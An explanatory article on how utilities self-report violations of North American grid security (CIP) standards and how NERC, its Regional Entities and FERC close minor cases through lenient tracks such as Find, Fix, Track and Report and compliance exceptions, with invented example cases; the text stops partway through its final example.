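# Self-reporting and lenient handling of minor violations of North American grid security rules

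## What happens when a utility breaks a grid security rule?

The bulk power system is the network of large power plants, high-voltage lines and control centres that carries electricity across North America. The companies that own and run it must follow reliability standards. Many of these concern engineering, such as how to maintain the equipment that disconnects a faulty line. Another group, the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, concerns security, including who may enter a control centre, who may log in to its computers, and how quickly the company deals with known flaws in its software.

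Utilities find and report most violations of CIP standards themselves, and regulators close most of the minor ones without a penalty if the utility fixes the problem. A violation could in theory bring a penalty of more than a million dollars a day, but most cases end with nothing close to that.

### Who writes and enforces the rules

Congress created the present system in 2005 by adding section 215 to the Federal Power Act, two years after a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a private non-profit, writes the standards. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), a federal agency, approves them and oversees their enforcement. A standard becomes binding only when FERC approves it. It then applies to the users, owners and operators of the bulk power system, as FERC (2026) explained in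 a February notice about the CIP standards.

NERC delegates most of the daily enforcement to six Regional Entities, each responsible for part of the continent. For example, Texas RE covers most of Texas, and the Western Electricity Coordinating Council (WECC) covers the western states. Regional Entity staff audit utilities, receive reports of violations and work out how to resolve each case. FERC can also enforce the standards independently, as it noted in its *Order Accepting with Conditions the Electric Reliability Organization's Petition* (2012), and its staff carry out some CIP audits. Those audits are not public, but FERC staff publish the general lessons. In the 2025 fiscal year, they found that most of the security processes they examined met the requirements, with some gaps, according to a summary by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard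 Compliance Risks in FY2025*.

NERC calls the companies under its rules "registered entities" because each must register for the functions it performs, such as owning transmission lines or operating a generator. Here, "utility" means any registered entity, including those that are not utilities in the everyday sense.

### Why small lapses are constant

The CIP standards set the results a utility must achieve and mostly let it choose the technology, but many of the duties are very specific and come with deadlines.

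Software patches are a good example. A utility must list the sources from which it learns of new security patches for its protected systems. Texas RE, a Regional Entity, describes the deadlines in its slides *Security Patch Management* (2026). At least once every 35 days, the utility must check those sources and evaluate which new patches apply to its equipment. Within 35 days of finishing that evaluation, it must install each applicable patch, write a dated plan to address the flaw another way, or revise an existing plan. These recurring deadlines are not especially tight. A patch released the day after one evaluation can wait about 70 days before the utility has to act on it.

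When someone's employment ends, the utility must also remove that person's ability to enter protected areas unescorted and to log in remotely, and it must finish within 24 hours. ReliabilityFirst's *Enforcement Explained*, an article from the Regional Entity for the Great Lakes and mid-Atlantic area, reports many violations of this rule in recent years and singles out the difficulty of tracking vendors' staff. A utility may not hear for days that a contractor's technician has changed jobs.

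A further set of rules covers changes to the configuration of protected computers, which the utility must authorise and record.

Each of these tasks is simple, but a utility has to perform them many times. For example, a utility that tracks 200 software products and has to check each one every 35 days must make more than 2,000 checks a year. If it completed 99.9% of them on time, it would still break the rule about twice a year. A post on Energy Central, a website for people in the power industry, points out that the patch check covers every version of every software and firmware product on the devices inside the protected network. The post argues that this makes sense for products that often need patches but wastes effort on products that almost never do. A missed check counts as a violation for either kind of product.

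Five CIP standards accounted for more than 800 reported violations in 2025, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Says Violation Backlog Dropped in 2025* (2026). The most-reported engineering standard, which covers the maintenance of protective equipment, accounted for 89. The standards on system security (CIP-007), configuration changes (CIP-010) and personnel (CIP-004) were the most-reported CIP standards in the first half of the year. In its mid-year enforcement report, *Compliance Monitoring and Enforcement Program and Organization Registration and Certification Program* (2025), NERC attributed this to the "high frequency conduct" that the three standards involve. Fewer than 10% of all the violations that NERC and the Regional Entities processed in those six months, under both the security and the engineering standards, posed a moderate or serious risk to the grid.

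A citation such as "CIP-007-6 R2" refers to the second requirement in version 6 of standard CIP-007. The version numbers change often. FERC (2026) approved another round of revisions in March to accommodate virtualization, in which one physical machine runs several simulated ones.

### From discovery to self-report

In an invented example, an employee at a control centre resigns and leaves at noon on a Friday. The rule gives the utility 24 hours, until noon on Saturday, to shut off the employee's badge. The manager forgets to tell the badge office, and the badge keeps working until noon on Wednesday, when a clerk compares the list of current staff with the list of active badges and notices the extra name. The utility has missed the deadline by four days.

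The clerk's comparison is an internal control, one of the company's own procedures for preventing, detecting or correcting violations. Utilities find most violations through such controls. In the first half of 2025, NERC and the Regional Entities received 863 reports of potential noncompliance, their term for a suspected violation they have not yet resolved. Utilities' own controls for detecting violations had identified nearly 80% of them. Violations are also found through Regional Entities' audits and spot checks, and through self-certifications, in which a Regional Entity asks a utility to state whether it complies with a particular requirement.

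Figures on self-discovery need some care because a utility that knows an audit is coming has an extra reason to look for violations. NERC told FERC in 2011 that utilities had identified 70% of all compliance issues themselves, but that figure included self-reports made ahead of a scheduled audit. NERC's *Registered Entity Self-Report and Mitigation Plan User Guide* (2024) tells utilities to disclose whether they found the problem while preparing for an audit. The Regional Entity then decides whether the report deserves credit when it sets any penalty.

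The utility next files a self-report through Align, the online system that NERC and the Regional Entities share. It files a separate report for each requirement that it may have broken. The guide lists what a good report covers:

- **Discovery:** how and when the utility found the problem, who found it, and which internal control, if any, brought it to light.
- **Description:** which requirement the utility broke, what happened and where, how many devices or people were involved out of how many in total, and when the violation began and ended.
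- **Extent:** whether the same failure occurred anywhere else. In the badge case, the utility would check its other recent leavers.
- **Cause:** why it happened, including any procedure or control that did not work as intended.
- **Risk:** the harm that could have followed, the harm that did follow, and how likely harm was.
- **Mitigation:** what the utility has done or will do to correct the violation and to stop it from happening again.

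The utility should also state whether it has broken the same requirement before and, if so, why the problem came back after the earlier repair. This is probably the most revealing item on the list, because an explanation such as a manager's forgetfulness is less convincing after a repeat violation. Sensitive details, such as network addresses and vulnerability assessments, go into a separate secure evidence store.

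NERC wants the report as soon as practical, typically within three months of discovery. A utility can file using preliminary information and add to it later. If more than three months pass, the utility should explain why, and undue delay can count against the utility when the Regional Entity decides the outcome.

### Whether a utility has to report itself

NERC encourages self-reporting but does not require it. Under Appendix 4C of its Rules of Procedure, which governs monitoring and enforcement, a utility may choose whether to file a self-report, and the 2024 guide describes its contents as suggestions that create no binding norms. Utilities still have an incentive to report because NERC's guidelines on sanctions direct Regional Entities to consider whether a utility reported the violation itself and voluntarily corrected it.

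A utility has much less freedom once a regulator asks it a question. Regional Entities can take action against utilities that fail to provide requested data, and WECC did so three times in the first months of 2026, according to its *Oversight Trends Update* (2026). Another standard, CIP-008, requires utilities to report certain security incidents, including cyberattacks. The choice over self-reporting concerns rule violations, most of which involve no attack. In the badge case, if the clerk disabled the badge and told nobody, the Regional Entity might learn of the lapse at the next audit, or never.

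As of August 2026, the statutory maximum penalty is $1,584,648 per violation, per day, according to *Civil Monetary Penalty Inflation Adjustment* in eCFR, the government's online copy of the regulation. FERC adjusts this figure for inflation. The maximum in force when the regulator assesses the penalty applies, even if the violation happened years earlier, as FERC explained when it set the current amount in January 2025. Four days of an active badge could therefore carry a theoretical maximum of more than $6 million.

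Actual penalties have been far smaller. Between June 2008, when NERC filed its first penalties, and March 2012, it filed penalty notices covering more than 3,100 violations. The penalties totaled about $18 million, or less than $6,000 per violation, and many violations drew a penalty of zero. Even before the lenient tracks had taken over most minor cases, then, a utility with a small lapse had little reason to fear the statutory maximum and more reason to worry about the work each case involved.

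### From screening to closure

When a report arrives, the Regional Entity first applies a preliminary screen. As FERC described it in 2012, this is a short check of whether the company is registered for the relevant function, and whether the requirement applies to it and is enforceable. The screen removes cases that could not be violations, but it does not determine whether the utility broke the rule.

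Staff then assess the risk, considering what could have happened as well as what did, and rate it minimal, moderate or serious. In the badge case they would want to know which doors the badge opened, whether anyone used it during the four days, and whether the former employee still had it. A badge in the manager's drawer poses less risk than one held by somebody who left after a dispute. The outcome of the case depends largely on the risk level and the utility's compliance history, its record of earlier violations.

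Mitigation often begins before any of this. Disabling the badge ends the violation but doesn't fix its cause. To do that, the utility might link its personnel records to the badge system, so that a resignation automatically cancels access, and have the clerk compare the two lists daily. According to NERC's guide, the violation ends on the day the utility corrects it, but mitigation may continue for months while the utility puts new safeguards in place.

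The last step is disposition, the formal decision on how to close the case. There are five main outcomes:

- **Dismissal:** the regulator drops the case because no violation occurred or because the standard did not apply to the company.
- **Compliance exception:** the regulator records a minimal-risk violation and closes it without a penalty.
- **Find, Fix, Track and Report:** the regulator closes a corrected minimal-risk or moderate-risk violation without a penalty.
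- **Spreadsheet Notice of Penalty:** NERC files a short-form penalty notice with FERC, for a violation that warrants more than the lenient tracks but not a full filing.
- **Full Notice of Penalty:** NERC files a detailed notice with FERC, generally for the violations that pose the greatest risk.

Some utilities with approved internal controls can also record minimal-risk violations in a periodic log instead of reporting each one separately. Most logged cases end as compliance exceptions.

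FERC has 30 days after a penalty notice to step in, either on its own initiative or because the utility appeals. Otherwise, the penalty takes effect automatically. By March 2012, FERC had chosen to review only one of 561 notices on its own initiative. The two tracks without penalties have no waiting period because there is no penalty to review.

Even the simpler cases can take a while. WECC needs more than 180 days to process 55% of the violations it receives. Across all regions, about 80% of the mitigation that utilities completed over the last five years was done within six months of the report, so in many cases the utility has finished its repairs before the regulator decides how to classify the violation.

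NERC treats a high volume of self-reports as a sign that utilities are good at catching their own mistakes. That may be right, but utilities that write up small lapses neatly and then repeat them could produce the same volume. PolicyRisk, a website that summarises federal notices, cites a FERC estimate that reporting and record-keeping under the CIP standards take American companies 833,369 hours a year. A regulator that forgives minor violations in exchange for a report assumes that some of this work makes the grid more secure. Does leniency for minor, reported lapses lead to candour and lasting repairs, or mostly to paperwork?

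## Why did regulators stop penalising every minor violation?

Regulators stopped penalising every minor violation mainly because they could not keep up. In the first years of mandatory standards, NERC and the Regional Entities could either dismiss a reported violation or take it through the formal penalty process. A missing document went through the same process as a failure that endangered the grid. By 2011, reports were arriving faster than staff could close them. Over the next four years, FERC allowed NERC to close more and more minor cases without a penalty, with conditions each time.

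### A growing backlog

NERC filed its first 37 penalty notices in June 2008. Even a zero-dollar penalty had to go through the 30-day wait at FERC. FERC saw that this was too much work for small cases, and in 2009 encouraged NERC to match the format and detail of each notice to the seriousness of the violation.

By September 2011, NERC and the Regional Entities had about 3,300 open cases. Around 200 new ones came in each month and staff resolved about 176, according to FERC's March 2012 order. The backlog was growing by about 24 cases a month, and the cases already open would have taken almost 19 months to clear at that rate. NERC estimated that a new case would take two to three years to resolve if nothing changed.

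NERC told FERC that the vast majority of violations posed a minimal risk. Regulators and utilities still had to take each small lapse through the formal process, and NERC argued that this drew effort away from more serious violations. Hiring more staff might have shortened the queue, but utilities would still have had to do this work.

### What NERC proposed

NERC (2011) announced a new approach in August and on September 30 asked FERC to approve it. More serious violations would still lead to penalty notices, some in a shorter spreadsheet format. Lesser ones could go through Find, Fix, Track and Report (FFT), which NERC intended for administrative and documentation lapses and some failures to carry out maintenance or testing programmes.

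Under FFT, a utility would fix the problem, state that it had done so, and keep the evidence in case an auditor checked later. It would not have to submit a formal mitigation plan. NERC would then add the case to a monthly spreadsheet that it sent to FERC for information. Because nobody would formally find that the utility had broken a rule, NERC called these cases "possible violations" even after closing them. They would still be part of the utility's compliance history.

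NERC started using the track before FERC ruled on it. It sent the first list, of 117 possible violations at 59 utilities, along with the petition. By the end of February 2012 it had sent five more lists, for a total of 428 possible violations.

Everyone who commented supported the idea. Their support is weak evidence in its favour because many of them were companies that would otherwise face penalties, although the national association of state utility regulators also backed it. A group of electricity cooperatives acknowledged that the plan meant trusting enforcement staff to judge risk from limited records. Commenters disagreed mainly about details. For example, the PPL Companies, a group of affiliated utilities, asked FERC to leave FFT cases out of a utility's compliance history. FERC refused, noting that a utility could contest the violation through the ordinary process if it wanted a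 clean record.

### The conditions FERC set in 2012

FERC accepted the proposal in March 2012 but changed it in several ways.

FERC limited FFT to minimal-risk violations, although NERC had wanted to include moderate-risk ones too. FERC said it had too little experience of how NERC and the eight Regional Entities that existed then would judge risk. It was particularly worried that they would rate a violation as low-risk because no harm had followed. The restriction had little effect at first, because NERC had rated only 19 of the 428 cases as moderate.

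FERC was stricter about failed repairs than NERC had proposed. Under NERC's proposal, a utility that did not finish a repair could have received FFT treatment again under a new tracking number. FERC said a utility that certified a repair it had not made had abused the leniency it received. Such a case would have to go to a Notice of Penalty, and the violation would be counted from the day it began, not the day somebody discovered the failed repair. Because the maximum penalty grows with each day of a violation, the earlier start date could lead to a larger penalty.

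To confirm that repairs were real, FERC also required a sworn statement from a company officer who knew about the work. NERC asked FERC to let other employees sign instead, but FERC refused in May 2012, saying that the officer's signature ensured that senior people knew about both the violation and the repair.

NERC had planned to withhold the names of all utilities on its FFT lists because it read FERC's regulations as forbidding disclosure. FERC disagreed, comparing an FFT case to a negotiated settlement, which NERC may publish. Publication would let similar companies learn from the case and give state regulators and the public the information needed to hold the utility to account. But FERC kept an existing exception for cases that involve a cybersecurity incident or whose disclosure would endanger the grid. In practice, Regional Entities removed the names from cases under the CIP standards.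 Other utilities can still learn from those cases, but the utility responsible faces little public pressure.

FERC gave itself 60 days to review each case. BGE, a utility, had asked it to treat cases as closed as soon as NERC filed them. FERC agreed that utilities needed finality but said it could not give up the independent enforcement power Congress had given it. It chose 60 days instead of the 30 it has for penalty notices because a monthly list might be long. After that, a case would stay closed unless the utility had misrepresented important facts. FERC expected to reopen cases rarely, for instance if the repair didn't seem to address the problem.

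### Faster processing, and a dispute over a signature

The new track sped up the work. In the 16 months before September 2011, NERC filed an average of 102.5 violations a month, counting penalty notices of both kinds. Over the next 16 months the average, which now included FFT cases, rose by nearly half, to 151.25. The number of open cases from before 2011 fell by about 80%. These figures come from NERC's one-year report, as summarised in FERC's *Order on Compliance Filing* (2013). They leave out dismissals, which probably explains why the earlier average is lower than the 176 a month in NERC's petition. In the Northeast, the average processing time for the kinds of cases that qualified for FFT fell from nine months to 5.7.

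FERC's staff also reviewed a random sample of 100 of the roughly 820 FFT cases and concluded that all 100 qualified for FFT treatment. However, a small number of the CIP cases lacked a clear record of the root cause. That gap is significant because a utility that doesn't know why a violation happened may not be able to prevent it from recurring.

Processing became faster, as expected, because a row in a spreadsheet takes less work than a penalty notice. It was harder to tell whether the grid had become more reliable. NERC said that its staff could now devote more time to serious violations, but FERC wanted more specific evidence of the effect on reliability. NERC also conceded that the Regional Entities were not judging risk consistently and sometimes gave little basis for rating a case as minimal risk. FERC found the outcomes reasonable on balance and let the programme grow.

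NERC had asked for five changes, and FERC approved four of them, some with conditions:

- FFT could now cover a "limited pool" of moderate-risk violations. NERC had given only one example of what would qualify, so FERC told it to report back within a year and justify each case.
- A case could go on the list before the utility had finished the repair. FERC added a limit of 90 days, because an open-ended promise would weaken the incentive to act quickly.
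- Regional Entities could post their cases online, replacing NERC's monthly filing to FERC. NERC had been spending about a month and a half on each filing.
- NERC could review a sample of cases after they appeared instead of checking every case beforehand.

The fifth request was to drop the officer's sworn statement when a Regional Entity had already verified the repair. NERC argued that senior managers do more good by supporting a strong compliance programme than by certifying individual repairs, and that experience with FFT no longer justified the burden. Trade associations agreed. FERC refused again, saying that NERC had not shown the burden to be excessive and that active involvement by senior management was one sign of a good compliance programme.

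FERC wanted the signature to prove that a repair had happened, but also to make executives aware of the violations. An officer who has to sign for every repair will at least notice if the company needs a lot of them. If the signature had been meant only as proof, NERC would have had a good argument, since an executive's word adds little once a regulator has checked the repair.

In September 2014, FERC allowed NERC to keep using FFT for certain moderate-risk cases and asked for further reporting on them, according to FERC's summary of the decision.

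### Are some of the rules unnecessary?

NERC had justified FFT by saying that many violations posed little risk. At the end of its 2012 order, FERC replied that if that was true, some of the requirements probably did little to protect the grid, and it invited NERC to propose removing them. In 2013 FERC approved the retirement of a group of requirements that offered little protection or duplicated others. It repeated its 2012 argument in *Order on Electric Reliability Organization Reliability Assurance Initiative and Requiring Compliance Filing* (2015).

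The argument works well for some of the paperwork. When NERC rewrote the CIP standards in 2013, it dropped a rule that a utility's security policy must be "readily available", because people were confused about what that meant. It also dropped the requirement to keep a list of everyone authorised to enter protected areas or use protected systems, because such a list is only one way to show that nobody else has access.

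It works less well for rules such as the 24-hour deadline for cancelling a former employee's access. Most late cancellations do no harm because most former employees do not intend any, but the rule exists to guard against the rare one who does. Whether a requirement is useful depends on what would happen if utilities stopped following it, which cannot be inferred from the share of violations that turn out to be minor.

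NERC itself observed in its 2011 petition that major disturbances, including the 2003 blackout, often result from several lesser mistakes happening at once. FERC cited this in 2015 when it told NERC to explain how a system focused on high-risk violations would detect dangerous combinations of small ones. The large number of minor violations is therefore a reason to look for useless rules, but it doesn't prove that most of the rules are useless.

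### The attempt to write self-correction into the standards

NERC also tried to reduce the number of violations by changing the standards. In January 2013, it asked FERC to approve version 5 of the CIP standards. Seventeen requirements in that version obliged utilities to carry out their security policies in a way that would "identify, assess, and correct" deficiencies. These requirements covered areas such as training, access to protected systems, system security and configuration changes.

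NERC described these as duties that utilities perform very often and in which a mistake usually poses less risk. NextEra, a large power company, argued that one mistake among thousands of correct actions did not necessarily deserve the time that the law requires for every potential violation.

The case of the former employee whose badge worked for four days too long shows how the new wording differed from FFT in practice. Under FFT, the utility still reports the missed deadline as a possible violation, and the regulator forgives it. Under the new wording, the missed deadline might not have been a violation at all if the utility caught, assessed and corrected it. NERC expected utilities to document lower-risk deficiencies for auditors to review later, and to report only the higher-risk ones individually.

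In Order No. 791, *Version 5 Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards* (2013), FERC approved the new standards but told NERC to remove the phrase "identify, assess, and correct" or find an equally effective way to address its concerns. FERC thought the wording was too vague to enforce. "Assess" could mean anything from a quick look at one mistake to a detailed search for its root cause, and "correct" could mean ending the problem, dealing with its effects or preventing another one.

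There was also no deadline, so, as FERC had pointed out, a utility could wait until just before an audit to look for its own lapses and then perhaps claim it had no violations because it was already correcting them. If the utility had corrected similar lapses before, the regulator might never have heard about them and would have no way to see a pattern.

NERC replied that utilities' systems vary too much for uniform definitions, and that each company's own procedures would determine the timing. It offered to explain the enforcement details in a later filing. MidAmerican, another power company, opposed any time limit because it would create another task to monitor. FERC was unwilling to approve the language before knowing what it meant.

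Utilities' comments gave it further reason for doubt, because they disagreed about whether the phrase created a new obligation. Perhaps the most damaging comment came from the Regional Entity for the Southwest Power Pool, whose staff would have had to apply the wording in audits. It disliked the existing approach, which treated every defect as a violation, but found the new language unclear and difficult to audit.

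FERC agreed with much of NERC's reasoning. It supported moving away from "zero tolerance" and accepted that utilities may not be able to prevent every violation of these requirements. It said that individual violations probably posed a low risk, although a single one could still cause significant harm and repeated ones could reveal weak controls. It suggested that NERC keep the requirements strict but let enforcement staff choose not to pursue low-risk violations. The Reliability Assurance Initiative, a reform of monitoring and enforcement that NERC was already developing, was a promising place to do this.

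FERC's approach still burdens utilities with writing up each lapse, but the regulator keeps a record of all of them and can respond if the same problem returns. Utilities also faced some uncertainty while NERC reworked the disputed phrase. In March 2014, FERC declined to clarify how they should treat it in the meantime, according to The National Law Review.

### The compliance exception

NERC presented the Reliability Assurance Initiative to FERC in November 2014. Half of it concerned monitoring. Regional Entities had been auditing utilities on three-year or six-year cycles. They would now decide what to audit and how often based on how much risk each utility posed to the grid and, if the utility volunteered for a review, how well its internal controls worked.

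The other half, on enforcement, introduced self-logging and the compliance exception. A compliance exception goes further than FFT because the Regional Entity never opens a formal enforcement action, and the utility has up to 12 months to fix the problem. About 70% of violations in 2013 and 2014 posed minimal risk, so the new track could cover most of the caseload.

FERC approved the initiative in February 2015, again with conditions. NERC had planned to rely on an existing clause in its rules that allowed "other approaches" to enforcement when circumstances called for them. FERC said it had approved that clause for limited use, not for a new way of handling a large share of all cases. It told NERC to write the main elements of the initiative into its Rules of Procedure, which NERC cannot change without FERC's approval.

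The longest argument was about whether to publish compliance exceptions. NERC wanted to keep them private. It said that publishing them could damage a company's reputation without any formal finding against it, and that many trivial cases would distract from the serious ones. MISO, which operates the grid in much of the central United States, warned that utilities might hesitate to log ambiguous problems if the logs became public. A coalition of public power companies, cooperatives and large electricity consumers wanted at least two years of public disclosure, so that the industry could learn from the cases and the system would stay credible.

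FERC sided with the coalition and ordered NERC to publish compliance exceptions in the same way as FFT cases. It noted that NERC had processed more than 2,000 violations through FFT since 2011 and that publication did not appear to have burdened utilities. This only partly answers MISO, because the count excludes any ambiguous cases that utilities kept to themselves. MISO's objection is weaker for security violations, however, because the public lists omit utilities' names in CIP cases.

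FERC accepted that compliance exceptions should generally not count against a utility when a regulator sets a later penalty. They could count if the utility's incomplete fix contributed to a later serious violation, or if a proper fix could have prevented it. If a utility broke the same or a closely related requirement again, the Regional Entity would have to consider whether it still deserved lenient treatment. FERC also required a formal review of a utility's internal controls before the utility could log its own violations, and gave itself the same 60-day review window as under FFT.

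NERC still had to explain how it would know whether the initiative was working. It proposed seven "success factors", including the trust of its regulators. In its *Order Conditionally Accepting Compliance Filings* (2015), issued that November, FERC found that none had clearly defined metrics. It told NERC to drop the one about trust, which nobody could measure objectively, and suggested alternatives such as the time utilities take to detect and repair violations. FERC also made utilities keep evidence about compliance exceptions for at least 18 months, because it feared that the 12 months NERC had proposed would let them discard records before or during a review.

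Commissioner Cheryl LaFleur supported the order. She wrote that the initiative existed because reliability work had become "unsustainably bogged down in paperwork" on relatively minor issues. But she did not want FERC to recreate the problem by demanding overly detailed analysis or making NERC justify the programme repeatedly. The reviews have continued nonetheless. One in 2025 found no issues with either FFT or compliance exceptions, according to RTO Insider's *FERC, NERC Praise Low-Risk Violation Handling* (2025).

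## What decides whether a violation is penalised, tracked or only recorded?

The outcome depends mainly on how much risk the violation posed and whether the utility has had a similar violation before. Who discovered the violation matters less. A Regional Entity can close a violation as a compliance exception, the lightest track, even if its own auditors found it.

Enforcement staff at a Regional Entity establish the facts of each case, rate the risk, evaluate the repair and look at the utility's compliance history, according to *Violation Trends and Compliance Enforcement Updates* by Brown, De Saedeleer and colleagues. Then they choose a track and calculate any penalty.

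### The five outcomes compared

Appendix 4C of NERC's Rules of Procedure sets out two lenient alternatives to ordinary enforcement: Find, Fix, Track and Report (FFT) and the compliance exception. The table compares them with the other ways a case can end.

| Outcome | Risk level | Deadline for the repair | Penalty | Effect on compliance history | What NERC publishes | Who can review it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
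| Dismissal | None, because there was no violation | None | None | None | Nothing | NERC or the Regional Entity decides |
| Compliance exception | Minimal | 12 months after posting | None | Generally does not raise later penalties | Short summary | NERC and FERC, for 60 days |
| FFT | Minimal or moderate | 12 months after posting | None | Counts | Short summary | NERC and FERC, for 60 days |
| Spreadsheet Notice of Penalty | Usually moderate, sometimes minimal | Set for each case | Yes, but it can be zero | Counts | Short notice | FERC, for 30 days; the utility can appeal |
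| Full Notice of Penalty | Usually the most serious | Set for each case | Yes, but it can be zero | Counts | Detailed notice | FERC, for 30 days; the utility can appeal |

The public lists of compliance exceptions and FFT cases omit the utility's name if the case involves a CIP standard.

The lenient tracks are much broader than they were in 2012, when FFT covered only minimal-risk violations that the utility had already repaired. In 2013, FERC set a 90-day limit for unfinished repairs. The limit is now 12 months after posting, according to NERC's *Annual Report on the Find, Fix, Track and Report and Compliance Exception* (2024), which does not distinguish between the two tracks on this point. NERC also now closes most moderate-risk violations through FFT instead of spreadsheet penalty notices, so a utility whose violation posed a moderate risk will probably pay nothing.

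Compliance exceptions are much more common than FFT cases. Between October 2022 and September 2023, NERC posted 888 compliance exceptions and 173 FFT cases. About 64% of each involved the CIP standards.

On both tracks, the utility must fix the problem, regulators must be able to see the facts, and NERC must be able to track the case to spot wider risks. The utility can refuse lenient treatment and go through the ordinary process, which it might do if it thinks it never broke the rule. If it accepts and then misses the repair deadline, NERC can revoke the treatment, though this seems to be rare. NERC originally posted 890 compliance exceptions for 2022–23 and revoked only two, for missed deadlines or other reasons.

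Neither track carries a penalty. For a utility, the main difference is that an FFT case can raise the penalty for a later violation, while a compliance exception generally does not.

### How regulators judge risk

Every requirement in NERC's standards has two official ratings. The Violation Risk Factor reflects how much harm could follow from breaking the requirement, and the Violation Severity Level reflects how far a utility fell short of it. Regional Entities start from these ratings but can depart from them. In 2011 NERC declined to set rigid criteria, but told FERC that staff would also consider the size of the utility, the location of its equipment on the grid, the effect on its neighbours and the likelihood of a repeat.

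NERC's list of the most serious violations includes those that involve extended outages, cascading blackouts, systemic failures, gross negligence or deliberate misconduct. FERC said in its 2012 order that it expected a full Notice of Penalty for each of these.

It is harder to decide which violations should be rated minimal risk, a rating that can bring the lightest treatment. FERC reviewed the first 428 FFT cases before it ruled on the programme. It found the overwhelming majority of the risk assessments satisfactory but objected to the reasoning in several, and used those cases to explain how Regional Entities should judge risk in future.

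FERC's first point was that a lack of harm does not show that the risk was low. In one case, a technician had to drill holes in a substation floor next to the relays that detect faults on a 345-kilovolt line and trigger the equipment that disconnects it. Worried that the vibration would set the relays off, the technician disabled both the primary and the backup ones, and the company did not tell the transmission operator until four minutes later. NERC rated the actual risk as minimal because the lapse was brief and affected only part of the line's protection. FERC replied that the grid could have been at serious risk during those four minutes, and that assessments should not rest on a "no harm, no foul" theory. A short lapse makes an accident less likely but does not limit the damage it could cause.

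FERC also wanted risk assessments to rest on facts instead of assumptions. Another utility had failed to document and publish its requirements for connecting new facilities to its system. The assessment rated the risk as minimal partly because engineers would presumably have discussed the same requirements while studying each proposed connection. FERC did not see how a discussion that might have taken place made up for the lack of written requirements.

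In a third case, a utility's procedures did not clearly define a "misoperation", which is a failure of protective equipment to work as it should. Employees understood the term in different ways, so they did not log or investigate every potential misoperation. NERC had rated this as a moderate risk, and FERC agreed. FERC said that a violation poses more than a minimal risk if it reveals a serious shortcoming in the utility's reliability processes, because such a shortcoming can produce many more violations, some of them much worse.

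Finally, FERC said that later events should not affect the risk rating. Standard CIP-004 then required a list of people with access to critical computer systems, and one utility had left two contractors off its list. The assessment rated the risk as minimal because the utility later decided that the systems were not critical. FERC accepted that the risk might have been minimal but wanted the assessment to consider the period when the names were missing.

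Protections that were already in place can lower the assessed risk of a violation. On multiple occasions over three years, one company failed to tell the transmission operator that it was running three generators in manual voltage control. It used manual control while starting them up, because their design required it, and this helped to keep the system stable. FERC cited the case as an acceptable example of minimal risk. A Regional Entity can also give credit for the utility's compliance with other standards at the time, if that compliance really reduced the danger.

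FERC also worried that splitting violations discovered together across several filings would give an inaccurate picture of their combined risk.

FERC's staff now rarely dispute the ratings. NERC withdrew only 13 of the 4,884 compliance exceptions it processed between 2020 and early November 2024 at the staff's request, which it describes as a 99.7% success rate (*Supplemental Filing of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, 2024). This is good evidence that NERC and FERC agree about what minimal risk means, but weaker evidence that the ratings are right, because FERC's staff mostly rely on the same information that the utility gave the Regional Entity.

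Regional Entities may not always apply FERC's warning about broken processes strictly. By August 2025 they had assigned standard cause codes to 1,800 cases. NERC reported that month that more than 40% of the causes were either ineffective preventive controls or missing or deficient policies or procedures. Yet more than 90% of the cases processed in the first half of the year posed a minimal risk. These figures don't contradict each other, because they cover different sets of cases and FERC's warning applies only to serious shortcomings. But they suggest that Regional Entities often see a faulty procedure as a minor problem.

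### What self-reporting earns

Self-reporting can help a utility by influencing the choice of track and by reducing the penalty if there is one.

FERC said in 2012 that NERC should take self-reporting into account when choosing how to handle a violation, including when it looks at a utility's compliance history. If a utility reported most of its past violations itself, NERC could take even a long list of them as a sign that the utility looks for problems and owns up to them. NERC said it would consider whether the report was prompt and robust.

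The PPL Companies wanted FERC to confirm that the period for prompt reporting starts only after a reasonable internal check, not when somebody first suspects a problem. FERC declined to set a general rule, but said that regulators could consider the circumstances of each report, including any fact-checking that led to it. A utility that spends two weeks confirming a suspected violation can explain the delay, but can't be certain that the Regional Entity will accept the explanation.

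The second benefit is the credit that NERC's Sanction Guidelines allow for self-reporting and voluntary correction. The credit has no value when there is no penalty, as is the case for most violations. It matters most to a utility that has committed a fairly serious violation.

For the remaining cases, the value of self-reporting depends on what happens to a similar violation that the utility does not report. Auditors' findings do not always lead to penalties, so utilities have less reason to come forward first than they would if penalties were certain. NERC said in its 2024 filing that compliance exceptions outside the self-logging programme can begin with a self-report, a compliance audit or another method of discovery. It also said that every utility is eligible for the newer, streamlined version of the track if the Regional Entity rates the risk as minimal and there are no aggravating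 factors, conditions that do not concern who found the violation.

It is unclear how often auditors' findings receive this treatment. Utilities reported or logged about 85% of violations themselves between January 2020 and early November 2024, and compliance exceptions made up 74% of the cases that NERC submitted to FERC. But NERC counts self-reports and audit findings together for compliance exceptions that did not come from a log, so these figures would not show whether a Regional Entity was much tougher on audit findings.

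The formal reward for reporting a minor violation is small. A utility that never looked for the problem can receive the same treatment as one that found and reported it. A utility that finds a violation and doesn't fix it is in a worse position, because regulators could treat the violation as deliberate from the time it was found. If the utility fixes the violation without reporting it, it breaks no duty to report, since self-reporting is voluntary.

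Self-reporting can also affect the risk rating indirectly, because a report shows that at least one of the utility's controls worked. If an auditor finds the violation, the Regional Entity has to ask why the utility did not, and the cause may be the kind of broken process that FERC had in mind.

### A patch installed 20 days late

An invented case shows how these factors interact. On 1 March, an analyst at a utility finishes evaluating a security patch and concludes that it applies to a workstation in a control centre. The utility has 35 days, until 5 April, to install the patch or adopt a dated plan for dealing with the flaw another way. It does neither in time, and a technician installs the patch on 25 April, 20 days late.

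The utility notices the missed deadline on 30 April, when an employee runs the monthly comparison of due dates and installation dates, and it reports itself in May. The workstation only displays archived data. It can't send commands to equipment, and a firewall separates it from the internet. The utility has never missed a patch deadline before. The technician had typed the wrong due date into a spreadsheet, so the utility changes the spreadsheet to fill in the due date automatically.

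This case would almost certainly end as a compliance exception. The regulator would first have to check which version of the standard the utility was following, because 11 revised CIP standards become mandatory on 1 July 2028 and utilities may adopt them early (ReliabilityFirst, *CMEP Monthly Update Letter August 2026*, 2026).

The outcomes below are less certain, since no formula converts a device and a number of days into a risk level.

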